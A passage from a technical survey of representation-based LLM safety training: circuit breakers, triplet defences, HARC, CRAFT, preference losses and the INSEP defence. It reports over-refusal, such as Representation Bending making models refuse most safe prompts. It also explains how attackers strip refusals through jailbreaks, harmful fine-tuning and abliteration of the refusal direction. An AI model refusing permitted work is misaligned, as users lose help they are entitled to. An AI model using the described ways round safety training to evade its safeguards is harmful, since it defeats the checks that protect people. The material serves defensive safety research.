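They tested the theory on CIFAR-10 with a three-layer network. Adding a penalty on the size of the weights raised accuracy under attack from 67.7% to 69.3% at a radius of 0.01, and from 46.7% to 48.2% at 0.02. The formula for K predicts that such a penalty will help, but the gains were small, and the experiment didn't test whether the bound is tight.

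*Generalization Bounds for Robust Contrastive Learning* (2023) bounds the worst-case loss differently, using a term for the divergence between the distributions of attacked and clean inputs. One version of the bound measures this divergence between the inputs themselves, and another measures it between their representations. The second version suggests a training method that pushes the representations of attacked inputs, as a group, towards those of clean inputs.

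### Which neighbourhood would cover a jailbreak?

Zou and Liu's main theorem allows any neighbourhood U(x), not only a ball, so in principle U(x) could contain every text that an attacker might write in place of a harmful request. But it is hard to specify such a set and then find its worst member.

A suffix attack adds a string of tokens to the end of a request. Its neighbourhood is easy to define as the request followed by any string of up to, say, 20 tokens. But training would have to find the worst string for every example, and there are too many strings to try them all.

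Paraphrases are harder because no formula defines them. The neighbourhood would be "all texts that ask for the same thing", and only a person or another model could decide whether a text belongs to it. Translations raise the same problem. They may share no words with the original, so a neighbourhood defined by a small number of edits or a small distance between input vectors would not include them.

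Enlarging the ball to include paraphrases and translations doesn't help, because at some size the neighbourhood of a harmful request also contains a benign text b. Let v be b's dot product with the harmful mean minus its dot product with the benign mean. The worst-case loss at the harmful request is at least max(0, 1 − v), since the attacker can choose b, and the loss at b is at least max(0, 1 + v). These sum to at least 2 for any v, so the average loss over the two texts is at least 1, which is no better than the loss of an encoder that maps everything to the origin. A ball doesn't follow the boundary between harmful and benign meaning, and the theorem is only useful for neighbourhoods that do.

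The attacker may also start from a kind of harmful request that the training data never contained. The theorem does not cover this case for any choice of U(x), because it assumes that x itself comes from the training distribution.

### Approximate attacks and linear classifiers

Nobody can search a large neighbourhood exactly, so adversarial training runs a number of steps of gradient ascent, which finds a bad x′ but not necessarily the worst one. The loss it finds cannot exceed the true maximum, so the measured L* may be too low, and a bound calculated from it may be false. Suppose the attack used in training finds an average loss of 0.55, while the true worst case is 0.75. The developer would calculate a limit of 10% on the mean classifier's errors, but the theorem only supports 50%. A stronger attack at test time could then push the error rate above 10%.

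A valid bound needs an upper limit on the loss over the whole neighbourhood, which certification methods try to compute. Training against stronger attacks narrows the gap but does not show how much of it remains.

Another mismatch with language models is that S* measures the errors of a linear classifier applied to the representation, and the three safety methods have no such classifier. Neither L* nor S* depends on the answer the model writes. If a developer used the mean classifier as a detector and blocked every prompt it labelled harmful, the bound would apply to the detector's decisions.

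### Training against attacks in practice

Several safety methods nevertheless use the same idea and put an attacker inside the training loop. One is the second version of the triplet defence. Simko and colleagues point out that plain harmful requests reveal little about the dangerous internal states of a model that already refuses them. They therefore use attacks to produce hard negatives, which here are harmful representations that closely resemble benign ones.

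The method inserts a small neural network, the attack module, between two of the model's layers at a randomly chosen depth. The module is trained to make harmful answers likely, then switched on whenever new harmful representations are collected for the triplet loss. As the model changes, the old attack stops working, so the module is retrained periodically. How much this adds to robustness against the tested attacks depends on the judge and the kind of attack.

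In Zou and Liu's terms, the neighbourhood here is the set of changes the module can make to the activations. It has no stated size, and gradient descent explores only part of it. Because the attack acts on activations instead of text, it may find states that no prompt can produce and miss others that a prompt can.

Simko and colleagues also measured how well the defence carries over to altered versions of a request. They altered 159 harmful requests and answers by random capitalisation and by translation into five languages. For each altered version, they divided how far training had moved its representation by how far training had moved the original's. They kept the smallest ratio for each request and averaged these across requests. A ratio near 1 means that even the least affected version's representation moved about as far as the original's.

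| Defence | Ratio, Euclidean distance | Ratio, cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Representation Bending | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Triplet defence | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Triplet defence with hard negatives | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Like L*, this measure takes the worst case in a neighbourhood of each request and averages over requests, but here the neighbourhood is a short list of variants that the researchers could check one by one. The results suggest that the triplet defence carries over to other languages and formats better than the older methods do, and that hard negatives add little to this. However, these results measure movement away from the old position, not distance from benign text.

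Latent adversarial training also attacks the model's internal representations. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* describes a targeted version, which searches a ball around a representation for points that could produce harmful behaviour, then trains the model to avoid that behaviour. Of the practical methods, this comes closest to the theorem's U(x), because the ball has a definite size. However, the ball surrounds a hidden state, so it covers a rewritten prompt only if the earlier layers map that prompt to a point inside it, and the training does not ensure that they do.

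*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* criticises such balls as an arbitrary geometric assumption and uses part of the model as the attacker instead. Its adversarial version, AdLIRA, divides the network into thirds and alternates between two phases.

1. The aligning phase trains only the middle third, so that the model responds to a disguised harmful instruction as it would to one that it refuses.
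2. The attack phase trains only the first third, to find new representations of harmful instructions that again produce the original harmful answers.

Each phase also has a loss that keeps the model's behaviour on benign instructions stable. Unlike the contrastive losses, these losses compare the model's output probabilities, so they contain a term for the answer.

The method worked much better against text attacks than against attacks on input vectors. On Gemma 2 9B, an automated text search succeeded on 57.1% of requests before the training and 1.5% after it. The success rate of an embedding attack with full control of the input vectors fell from 95.3% to 49.2% on the same model, and from 93.8% to 28.1% on Llama 3.1 8B. The weights of the first third can reshape representations in ways that a fixed ball would exclude, but the attack phase still missed many working attacks. The paper attributes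 this kind of limit to gradient descent, which can patch only the mechanisms it finds.

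## Does separating harmful from benign representations make a model refuse?

Separation alone doesn't make a model refuse. Training can move the representation of a harmful request a long way without changing the model's answer, because the later layers and output weights may be insensitive to movement in that direction. Models also represent harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Two recent methods, HARC and CRAFT, try to link separation to refusal by adding training terms that depend on the text the model generates.

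### Orthogonal states with the same output

In a toy model with two-dimensional representations and a vocabulary of two tokens, token A begins a harmful answer and token B begins a refusal. Their output weights are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Before training, a harmful request produces the final state (1, 0), so A scores 1 and B scores −1, and the softmax gives A a probability of 88%.

Suppose training moves this state to (0, 1). The new state is at right angles to the old one, so the circuit-breaker penalty is zero. If the benign representations haven't changed, the whole loss is zero. But the scores are still 1 and −1, so the model still begins the harmful answer 88% of the time.

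The gap between the scores of tokens A and B is the dot product of the state with (2, 2), the difference between the two tokens' output weights. Only movement along that direction changes the gap. The step from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is at right angles to it, so the gap stays the same. A much shorter step, from (0.1, 0) to (−0.1, 0), reverses which token scores higher. The distance a state moves therefore doesn't determine which token comes next.

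At the last layer, a harmful state can also satisfy a Euclidean margin without changing the model's output. The model rescales the final vector before applying the output weights, so the vector's length doesn't affect the scores. For example, a harmful state that grows from (100, 0) to (1700, 0) moves 1,600 units. If it ends up within 100 units of the harmful mean, it satisfies the triplet defence's margin of 1,500, but the output is unchanged.

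Two features of real models and their training make such failures less likely. The safety methods normally leave the output weights fixed. If training could change them too, it could rotate the states and the weights together without changing any score. Llama 3 8B also has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens but only 4,096 dimensions in its final state, so probably no movement of that state, apart from a change of length, leaves every token's probability unchanged. However, keeping the scores of the 50 leading tokens fixed constrains only 50 of those dimensions.

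The choice of layers also affects whether the output changes. Circuit breakers don't train the layers above layer 20, so those layers can't learn to undo the change. Representation Bending and the triplet defence apply their losses up to the last layer, so a shift in the representations has to persist up to the output. Both choices make the output likely to change, but they don't determine what it will change to.

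### Refusal or nonsense

Circuit breakers often produce nonsense. A judge that checks only for harmful content counts this as a success for the defence, just as it would a refusal. The two are quite different for the user, especially if the model misclassified a harmless request.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, measured coherent refusal and safety separately. They counted a reply as a coherent refusal only if it matched a list of refusal phrases and had a perplexity below 50 under the original model. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and a value of 50 corresponds to guessing among 50 equally likely tokens at each step. They used a classifier, Llama Guard, to label replies as safe or unsafe.

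The refusal and safety scores disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 replies. In 92% of these cases, Llama Guard rated the reply safe although it contained no recognisable refusal. In one set of 535 such replies, a test for repetition flagged only one as degenerate, and two thirds contained an explicit legal or ethical warning. Researchers therefore can't calculate a refusal rate by subtracting the share of unsafe answers from 100%.

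The same problem affects tests on harmless prompts. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, report that Representation Bending made Llama-3.1-8B refuse 88% of a set of safe prompts and Qwen-2.5-7B refuse all of them. But they told their judge to count off-topic and content-free replies as refusals. The Qwen model's score for following instructions fell from 0.536 to 0.004, so many of the replies counted as refusals may have been useless text. Their version of the method also squares the distances in its loss, so the outward push grows with distance. The original may therefore behave better.

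### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues identified the part of a model's representation that controls refusal. They calculated this "refusal direction" by subtracting the model's average activations over harmless instructions from its average activations over harmful ones. Adding the direction to the activations made chat models refuse harmless instructions, and removing it from every layer and position largely stopped them from refusing harmful ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeated the removal and reported that refusals of harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%.

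Arditi and colleagues changed the activations and found that the model's behaviour changed too. This was stronger evidence than a probe could provide, because a probe can find a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts even if nothing later in the model uses it.

Later work found more than one such direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared directions for different types of refusal and found that they were geometrically distinct. Adding them had broadly similar effects, though the style of the refusal varied with the direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, identified several refusal directions that work independently. They also showed that two directions at right angles are not necessarily independent, because changing one can alter the effect of the other. For example,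 if a later layer responds only when the sum of two coordinates exceeds a threshold, the effect of each coordinate depends on the other.

The circuit-breaker loss doesn't refer to any of these directions, so it can reach zero without moving a harmful state along any of them.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

Researchers often assumed that the refusal direction also represented harmfulness. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested this by comparing the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that a chat template adds to end the user's turn. They chose these positions because models refused far fewer harmful instructions without the closing markers.

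The researchers looked at cases where the model had accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. The model's representations of these requests grouped by harmfulness at the end of the instruction, but by whether the model would refuse at the end of the prompt. The researchers extracted a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.1, so they were nearly at right angles.

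Adding either direction to harmless instructions made models refuse them, so this test couldn't distinguish the two directions. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question after the instruction, asking whether the instruction could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". A model that treats a request as harmful should answer "Certainly".

| Instruction | Unchanged model | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
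|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The second row is more informative. Adding the refusal direction to a harmful instruction made the model switch to "No", but if the direction represented harmfulness, it should have made "Certainly" more likely. The direction seems to make words of refusal or denial more likely without making the model classify the instruction as more harmful.

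The experiment also leaves unclear what the refusal direction represents, because answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. When a reader pointed this out, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting refusal tokens. Without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", they expected the model to sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes still answer it with something like "No".

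Contrastive training can therefore move harmful and benign requests farther apart along the harmfulness direction without changing them along the refusal direction. The two directions are connected in ordinary use, since adding the harmfulness direction causes refusals. But Zhao and colleagues found that certain jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal largely intact. Under these attacks, a model can separate a harmful request from benign ones and still answer it.

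A separate detector can use the harmfulness signal to block requests that the model itself doesn't refuse. On harmful prompts that used persuasion to get past Qwen2, Zhao and colleagues' detector was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. But attackers can then target the detector.

### Separation without refusal after fine-tuning

Lee and colleagues (October 2026) show that a model can lose almost all its refusals and still separate harmful from benign prompts. They assumed an attacker who can change the weights, and fine-tuned six aligned models from four families on 5 to 100 harmful examples. With 100 examples, coherent refusals of harmful prompts fell from 91–100% to 0–6%.

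The researchers trained a linear probe on each original model to tell harmful from benign prompts, then applied it to the fine-tuned model without retraining. They measured the probe's AUROC, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen benign one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Across 24 tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC after fine-tuning was between 0.892 and 0.997, compared with 0.958 to 0.973 for the original model. Across all six models, the AUROC after fine-tuning on 100 examples ranged from 0.750 to 0.995.

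Some of this separation requires very little understanding of the prompts. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.834 to 0.846, although the probes beat it in 67 of 72 tests. Safety training wasn't needed either, since three base models scored 0.907 to 0.944, against 0.946 to 0.976 for their aligned versions. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, an exploratory study of a model family with public training checkpoints, found a similar difference between separation and behaviour. Harmfulness directions from late in pretraining had only a modest effect on the finished chat model, while those from any later training stage steered it much more effectively.

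A high AUROC also doesn't mean a detector with a fixed threshold still works. If harmful prompts score 3, benign ones score 1 and the threshold is 2, the detector makes no mistakes. If fine-tuning then lowers every score by 1.5, the ranking is still perfect but every harmful prompt falls below the threshold. Something similar happened in Lee and colleagues' experiment, where the probe's accuracy at its original threshold was at most 60% in 49 of the 72 tests and was lowest where the scores had shifted most.

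The researchers also tried to restore refusal by repairing the representations. They ran the original and damaged models on the same text and, at one layer, replaced the damaged model's entire state with the original's at every step. This brought refusals back when the layer was at or beyond a certain depth, even though the layers above it still had their damaged weights. Restoring only the component along the refusal direction achieved little in Llama-3.1-8B, so refusal in that model evidently depended on more of the original state than that one direction.

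They then froze Llama's first 18 layers, up to the depth where the repair had worked, and fine-tuned only the remaining 14. The frozen layers still produced the same representations for any given text, so the distances between harmful and benign prompts in those layers didn't change. Coherent refusals still fell from at least 92% to at most 1%. This attack requires access to the weights, so it doesn't show that a text attack could do the same. But it does show that good separation in the first 18 layers isn't enough to guarantee refusal if the later layers can change.

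### HARC and the link between harmfulness and refusal

Chua and colleagues, whose paper appeared in July 2026, tried to make the harmfulness and refusal signals appear together. Their method, HARC, measures the cosine between a prompt's representation and each direction, at the two positions that Zhao and colleagues had identified. If p is the cosine with the harmfulness direction and q the cosine with the refusal direction, the loss is

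- max(0, 0.5 − p) + max(0, 0.5 − q) for a harmful prompt;
- max(0, p) + max(0, q) for a harmless one.

The loss on a harmful prompt reaches zero when each of the two representations is within 60 degrees of its direction. HARC applies the same loss to the average representation of the first 32 tokens of the reply, using directions extracted from replies. This is meant to catch harmful requests that the model fails to recognise until it starts answering. Because training changes the model, the researchers recalculate the directions every 200 steps.

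HARC's formula adds two separate requirements without making q depend on p, despite the word "coupling" in the method's full name. A disguised request that activates neither direction may therefore still get through. However, HARC also has two terms that depend on the model's words. A cross-entropy term raises the probability of a written refusal to harmful prompts, and a divergence term keeps replies to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

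Chua and colleagues tested what each term contributes by adding them one at a time. The harm scores below are averages over three text attacks. The paper calls them attack success rates, but its appendix describes a judge's average rating, rescaled from 1–5 to 0–1. The last two columns give the share of safe prompts that each model refused.

| Training terms | Harm, Llama-3.1-8B | Harm, Qwen-2.5-7B | Safe prompts refused, Llama | Safe prompts refused, Qwen |
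|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 0.631 | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| Refusal text | 0.180 | 0.312 | 23.9% | 33.9% |
| Refusal text and divergence | 0.233 | 0.400 | 6.5% | 9.6% |
| All terms | 0.120 | 0.173 | 3.5% | 2.6% |

The two word-based terms alone account for about 70% of the total reduction in harm on Llama and about half on Qwen. Adding the direction-based terms then reduces both harm and unnecessary refusals, so the geometry seems to help. But the experiment doesn't show that geometry would be enough without training on refusals.

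HARC was least effective against an attack that disguises requests as code. On Llama-3.1-8B, the harm score for this attack fell only from 0.350 to 0.290. The disguised requests had almost no component along either direction at the end of the prompt, and Chua and colleagues argue that this left the loss with little signal to strengthen. On Llama-3.1-70B, the score fell further, from 0.688 to 0.242, while the other three attacks in that test scored below 0.01.

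When the researchers fine-tuned the HARC-trained Llama-3.1-8B further, about 160 harmful examples were enough to return it to its original behaviour. Circuit breakers gave partial protection until about 400 examples. The researchers didn't test attackers who know about HARC and target its directions.

### CRAFT's theorem

*Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents CRAFT, a method for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model may produce harmful reasoning and then end with a safe refusal. Luo, Wang and colleagues call this superficial safety alignment and try to prevent it by rewarding agreement between the model's hidden state and its text.

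Their method begins with contrastive training. It gathers representations of reasoning into safe, unsafe and intermediate "rethink" regions, using a triplet-style loss with a centre for each. It also trains a small network, the safety head, to estimate from the representation at the end of the reasoning how safe that reasoning is. Reinforcement learning then combines three rewards. One favours hidden states near the safe and rethink centres and away from the unsafe one, another favours safe answers, and the consistency reward is

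1 − |s − t|

where s is the safety head's score for the hidden state and t is an external evaluator's score for the answer. Both lie between 0 and 1. If the answer scores 0.95 and the hidden state 0.20, the consistency reward is only 0.25.

Luo and colleagues' theorem says that at a local optimum of the total reward, the expected value of |s − t| is at most Cε. Here ε is the size of a small change to the hidden representation, and C depends only on the Lipschitz constants of the safety head and of the projection that feeds it. The theorem assumes that

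- the projection and the safety head are Lipschitz continuous;
- for any model and any sufficiently small ε, another model exists with the same distribution of outputs and a final representation at most ε away;
- training reaches a local optimum of the total reward;
- the evaluator that scores the answers doesn't change during training.

The argument is by contradiction. If s and t were far apart, a small change to the representation could bring s closer to t without affecting the answer. That would raise the consistency reward, so the model couldn't have been at a local optimum.

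This proof has a gap because a Lipschitz constant limits how much s can change but doesn't ensure that s can change in the required direction. A safety head that always outputs 0.5 is Lipschitz continuous and compatible with all the stated assumptions. For a perfectly safe answer, the difference would then be 0.5 however small ε was, which contradicts the bound. The proof also works only if the gain in consistency outweighs any loss in the reward for the position of the hidden state. The optimiser won't take a small step that gains 0.01 on consistency but loses 0.02 on position.

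Even with these gaps repaired, the theorem would show only that the hidden state and the answer agree, not that the answer is safe. If both score 0, they agree perfectly and receive the full consistency reward. The reward for safe answers discourages this outcome, but the theorem gives no lower bound on t.

The second assumption is also a problem because it requires that representations can move while the outputs stay the same, as in the example of the orthogonal states. A model could therefore raise its consistency reward by changing its hidden state until the safety head gives it a high score, while still writing the same harmful reasoning. The theorem also covers only the model's expected behaviour on its training prompts, so it doesn't extend to prompts chosen by an attacker.

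CRAFT nevertheless reduced Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average score for harmful reasoning and answers from 0.524 to 0.099. The score fell only to 0.371 without the consistency reward, and to 0.279 without the reward for safe answers. The main tests scored answers with the same measure that training had rewarded, but when Llama Guard scored answers to a set of plainly harmful requests, the score for harmful answers also fell, from 0.358 to 0.051. Luo and colleagues haven't tested attacks aimed at the safety head itself.

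### Preference losses

Another family of methods contrasts whole answers instead of representations. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each training example contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. For safety, the preferred answer can be a refusal. If G is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, the loss is

−log σ(β · (G − G₀))

where G₀ is the value of G before training, β is a positive constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The loss falls as G rises. Because G is a difference, it can rise even if both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one loses probability faster.

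For example, suppose a model can answer "No", "Never" or "Yes" when a user asks it to help with something dangerous, and training favours "No" over "Never". G increases fastest when the state moves along the difference between the output weights of "No" and "Never", which is (2, 0) − (2, −1) = (0, 1). Adding this difference to the state moves it from (1, 0) to (1, 1).

| Answer | Output weights | Probability before | Probability after |
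|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (2, 0) | 47% | 24% |
| Never (rejected) | (2, −1) | 47% | 9% |
| Yes | (0, 3) | 6% | 67% |

G rises from 0 to 1, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.644. The lower loss suggests progress, but the model has gone from refusing 94% of the time to agreeing 67% of the time. "No" and "Never" have similar output weights, so subtracting one from the other mostly cancels what they share. The step therefore leaves the score of "No" unchanged and raises the score of "Yes" by 3.

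Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, observed this in real models. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt, the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they used preference training to teach models to refuse unsafe prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B from 80.5% to 54.8%. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that preferred and rejected answers both became much less likely on test data too.

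Razin and colleagues traced the problem to pairs of answers with similar internal representations. Like the collapse theorems, their analysis treats each representation as a free variable, but it led to a measure that works on real models. The measure adds up the hidden vectors along each answer, takes the dot product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. A higher value means the answers are more similar and the preferred one is more likely to lose probability. Removing the highest-scoring pairs from the training data prevented the fall in refusals, and worked better than adding a standard loss on the preferred answers. Distinct representations therefore do help a model learn to refuse in this setting, but the two answers' representations are the ones that need to differ.

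The effect of preference training can also vary between models. When Chua and colleagues ran DPO on models they had already trained with HARC, the average harm score over four attacks fell from 0.092 to 0.015 on Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 0.133 to 0.260 on Qwen-2.5-7B. They don't establish whether falling refusal probabilities caused the increase.

A loss on the refusal itself gives a direct bound on its probability. The cross-entropy of a written refusal is the negative logarithm of its probability, so if the loss over the whole text is 0.05, the model has about a 95% chance of writing that exact refusal. Developers usually report the average loss per token instead. For a refusal of 20 tokens, an average of 0.05 gives a total loss of 1 and a probability of about 37%, although other wordings may add to the overall chance of a refusal. The bound holds only for the prompt on which the developer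 measured the loss. If an attacker rewrites the prompt, the same refusal may be much less likely.

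## Does more separation mean more safety?

Models that separate harmful from benign prompts more widely tend to resist harmful prompts better, and some methods that widen the gap also make text attacks less successful. But an attacker who can edit the weights can use a clear gap to locate refusal in the model and remove it.

### Alignment as divergence estimation

Ordinary safety training separates representations even though its losses include no explicit term for separation. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) found in a synthetic setup that stronger training methods moved the clusters of safe and unsafe samples farther apart. Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, where they showed that common preference losses estimate a divergence between two probability distributions.

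The two distributions come from the training data. D⁺ contains prompts with their preferred answers and D⁻ contains prompts with their rejected answers. Training implicitly gives each answer y to a prompt x a reward

r(x, y) = β · ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π and π₀ are the answer's probabilities after and before training, and β is a positive constant. The general loss is

−E₊[g(r)] + E₋[f\*(g(r))]

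where E₊ and E₋ are averages over D⁺ and D⁻. The convex function f defines the divergence, f\* is its convex conjugate, and g is an increasing function that keeps the values within the range f\* accepts. A standard theorem states that the divergence between D⁺ and D⁻ is the largest value that E₊[T] − E₋[f\*(T)] can take for any function T. The loss is the negative of this expression with T = g(r), so its lowest possible value is minus the divergence.

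Binary classifier optimisation (BCO) is the easiest case to check. Apart from a constant offset in the reward, its loss is −E₊[ln σ(r)] − E₋[ln σ(−r)], where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function. An answer with density p in D⁺ and q in D⁻ contributes −p ln σ(r) − q ln σ(−r), which is lowest at r = ln(p/q). Substituting this back gives a minimum of ln 4 − 2J, where J is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. J is zero for identical distributions and ln 2 for distributions that don't overlap. Papernotes' summary of *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* gives the minimum for KTO, another preference loss, as one minus the total variation distance. For DPO there is only a bound.

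These equalities assume that training reaches the global minimum, that the averages cover the whole distributions instead of a sample, and that the model can produce any reward the formula requires. The last assumption generally fails. Suppose refusals make up 90% of the preferred answers to a harmful prompt and 10% of the rejected ones. The ideal reward is ln 9 ≈ 2.2 for refusing and −2.2 for helping. If β = 1 and the model originally refused half the time, these rewards would require a probability of 4.5 for refusing and 0.06 for helping. Probabilities must add up to one, so the loss stays above the stated minimum. The conclusion about behaviour still holds, because a model that reaches the lowest achievable loss in this example refuses about 95% of the time.

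### From refusal to separation

Separation follows most directly from compliance–refusal data. In this data, the preferred answer is a refusal for harmful prompts and a helpful reply for benign ones, and the rejected answer is the reverse. If a model learns this pattern, its answers show which kind of prompt it received. Haldar and colleagues proved that an optimally trained model implicitly assigns the correct safety label to a prompt with a probability above 0.5. This probability is at least as high with compliance–refusal data as with ordinary preference data. The proof requires that training favour an answer more as p/q rises, which they haven't rigorously established for DPO.

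The theorem is about probabilities, but it also constrains hidden states, because the model computes next-token probabilities from the final state. In the earlier two-token example, the difference between the output weights was (2, 2), which has length 2.83. If the model refuses harmful prompts 90% of the time and benign ones 10% of the time, the gap between its two token scores must change by 4.4 from one kind of prompt to the other. The two final states must then be at least 4.4/2.83 = 1.55 apart. If the output weights were ten times as large, the minimum distance would be 0.155.

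A model that refuses the right prompts must therefore separate them from the prompts it answers at the last layer, but not by any fixed distance, and it need not separate them at middle layers. Contrastive safety training relies on the converse, that separation leads to refusal, which the theorem doesn't support.

*f-GRPO & Beyond*, a February 2026 follow-up by Haldar, Mei and colleagues, extends the theory to reinforcement learning, where the training signal is a numerical reward for each answer. Answers with above-average rewards replace D⁺, and those with below-average rewards replace D⁻. The researchers proved that, with unlimited sampled answers and exact optimisation at each round, the expected reward rises above its starting value. For some choices of f and g, the model ends up giving only answers with the highest reward.

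This guarantee is about reward, so it applies to safety only if the reward measures safety. No answer can be both above and below average, so the two groups of answers never overlap, and the divergence between them is at its maximum from the start, whatever the reward measures. For safety training with an imperfect learned reward, the researchers propose a hybrid loss that also uses human preference data.

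### Distance as a safety indicator

Haldar and colleagues also measured separation directly, using the Bhattacharyya distance between the representations of safe and harmful prompts. If p(h) and q(h) are the densities of the two groups at a point h, the distance is

B = −ln ∫ √(p(h) · q(h)) dh

B is zero when the groups have the same distribution and infinite when they don't overlap. For two one-dimensional normal distributions with the same standard deviation s and means a distance m apart, B equals m²/(8s²). If m is 10, B is 12.5 when s is 1 but only 0.5 when s is 5. B doesn't change when every representation is multiplied by ten, which makes it a better measure than a raw margin.

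The table shows Papernotes' figures for Qwen2.5-1.5B. KLDO is a loss that Haldar and colleagues derived from their framework, and AdvBench and SALAD are collections of harmful prompts.

| Training loss | B | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, SALAD | Overall robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.10 | 4.6% | 59.1% | 5.6 |
| KTO | 4.25 | 1.0% | 56.9% | 41.8 |
| KLDO | 9.19 | 0.2% | 49.8% | 92.0 |
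| BCO | 11.77 | 0.6% | 45.4% | 76.0 |

Separation, measured by B, had a correlation of −0.82 with attack success on SALAD and 0.70 with overall robustness, so it accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the first and half in the second. These relationships are strong, but not strong enough to rank individual models reliably. DPO and KTO had almost the same separation but very different robustness scores, and BCO had the widest separation but a lower overall score than KLDO.

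Switching from ordinary preference data to compliance–refusal data raised both B and robustness. On the Qwen model, B rose from 3.34 to 9.19 and robustness from 60.8 to 92.0. On a Llama 3.2 model, B rose only from 4.53 to 5.75, but robustness rose from 31.1 to 95.0. The new data also taught the models directly when to refuse, which could by itself explain the higher robustness, so these results don't isolate the effect of separation.

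A separation measure may also reflect differences in vocabulary. *The Illusion of Intent*, presented at ICML 2026, tested probes that detected malicious prompts almost perfectly. Removing the most predictive words lowered their AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. Guessing would give 0.5, so the probes were usually ranking malicious prompts below benign ones. Any measure computed from prompts with different vocabularies could have the same weakness.

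Results also depend on how researchers measure separation. *Q-realign* (2026) reports that fine-tuning markedly reduced the separation between benign and malicious prompts while harmful answers increased. Lee and colleagues found that after fine-tuning had removed nearly all refusals, their probes often still ranked prompts well. Both findings can be true of the same model. If the gap between two normal distributions shrinks from 10 standard deviations to 4, the AUROC, which measures ranking, falls only from 1.000 to 0.998.

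### Training that widens the gap

Training a model for separation is a better test than comparing models that happen to differ in it. Zhao, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Enhancing Safety of Large Language Models via Embedding Space Separation*, did this with a loss that has two parts:

−(distance between harmful and safe representations) + λ · D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the fine-tuned and original models' outputs on harmless inputs, and λ sets its weight. The researchers report that the method made several open models substantially safer while keeping their general abilities comparable.

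Some attacks push the representation of a harmful request towards the safe region. More separation can help directly against these attacks, because the push acts on the representation itself, so it doesn't matter how much the earlier layers stretch differences between inputs. But the separation helps only if the later layers still produce a refusal across most of the wider gap, which the loss doesn't ensure. The benefit also disappears if the attacker can make the push as large as they like, as anyone with a copy of the model can.

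Comparing languages is a natural way to study separation, because the same model separates harmful from harmless prompts well in some languages and poorly in others. *The Hidden Space of Safety* (2025) found large differences between high- and low-resource languages in the representations of seven models. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability*, also from ICML 2026, found that harmful prompts lay closer to harmless ones in low-resource languages than in English, and that the size of this drop in separation correlated strongly with attack success.

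Limited training text could also explain that correlation. A model that has seen little text in a language may understand it poorly, which could cause both weak separation and missed refusals. The researchers therefore used the difference between each example's margin in English and its margin in the other language as a training signal. If a harmful request lies 8 units from the harmless prompts in English but only 3 in translation, the difference is 5. The training cut attack success in low-resource languages to near zero, and often to zero, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

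Both models already refused reliably in English, so moving another language towards the English arrangement connected its prompts to an existing refusal mechanism. This is good evidence that poor separation contributes to refusal failures in those languages, but it doesn't show that increasing separation in English would improve English refusals. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) makes a broader case for repairing representations. Across 23 models, opposed moral categories were often poorly separated, and correcting the representations improved robustness to attack.

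### How INSEP hides the refusal direction

An attacker who has the weights can exploit the separation between harmful and benign representations. They estimate the refusal direction by subtracting the average benign representation from the average harmful one, then edit the weights so that the model can no longer produce activations along that direction. This is called abliteration, and public tools automate it.

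Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, proposed a defence that reduces the separation this estimate depends on. If p is a prompt's component along the estimated direction, INSEP measures separability as

(average p for harmful prompts − average p for benign prompts)² / (variance of p for harmful prompts + variance of p for benign prompts)

Shrinking all representations doesn't change this ratio, so training can't lower it that way. Training is a game between a selection algorithm that searches for separable prompts and an adapter that learns to mix them.

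1. Draw 128 harmful and 128 benign prompts and run them through the current model.
2. Find the axis along which the harmful prompts lie farthest from the benign ones relative to their spread, and select the 64 prompts of each kind that are easiest to separate on it.
3. Recompute the refusal direction from the selected prompts, as an attacker would, and measure separability along it at several layers.
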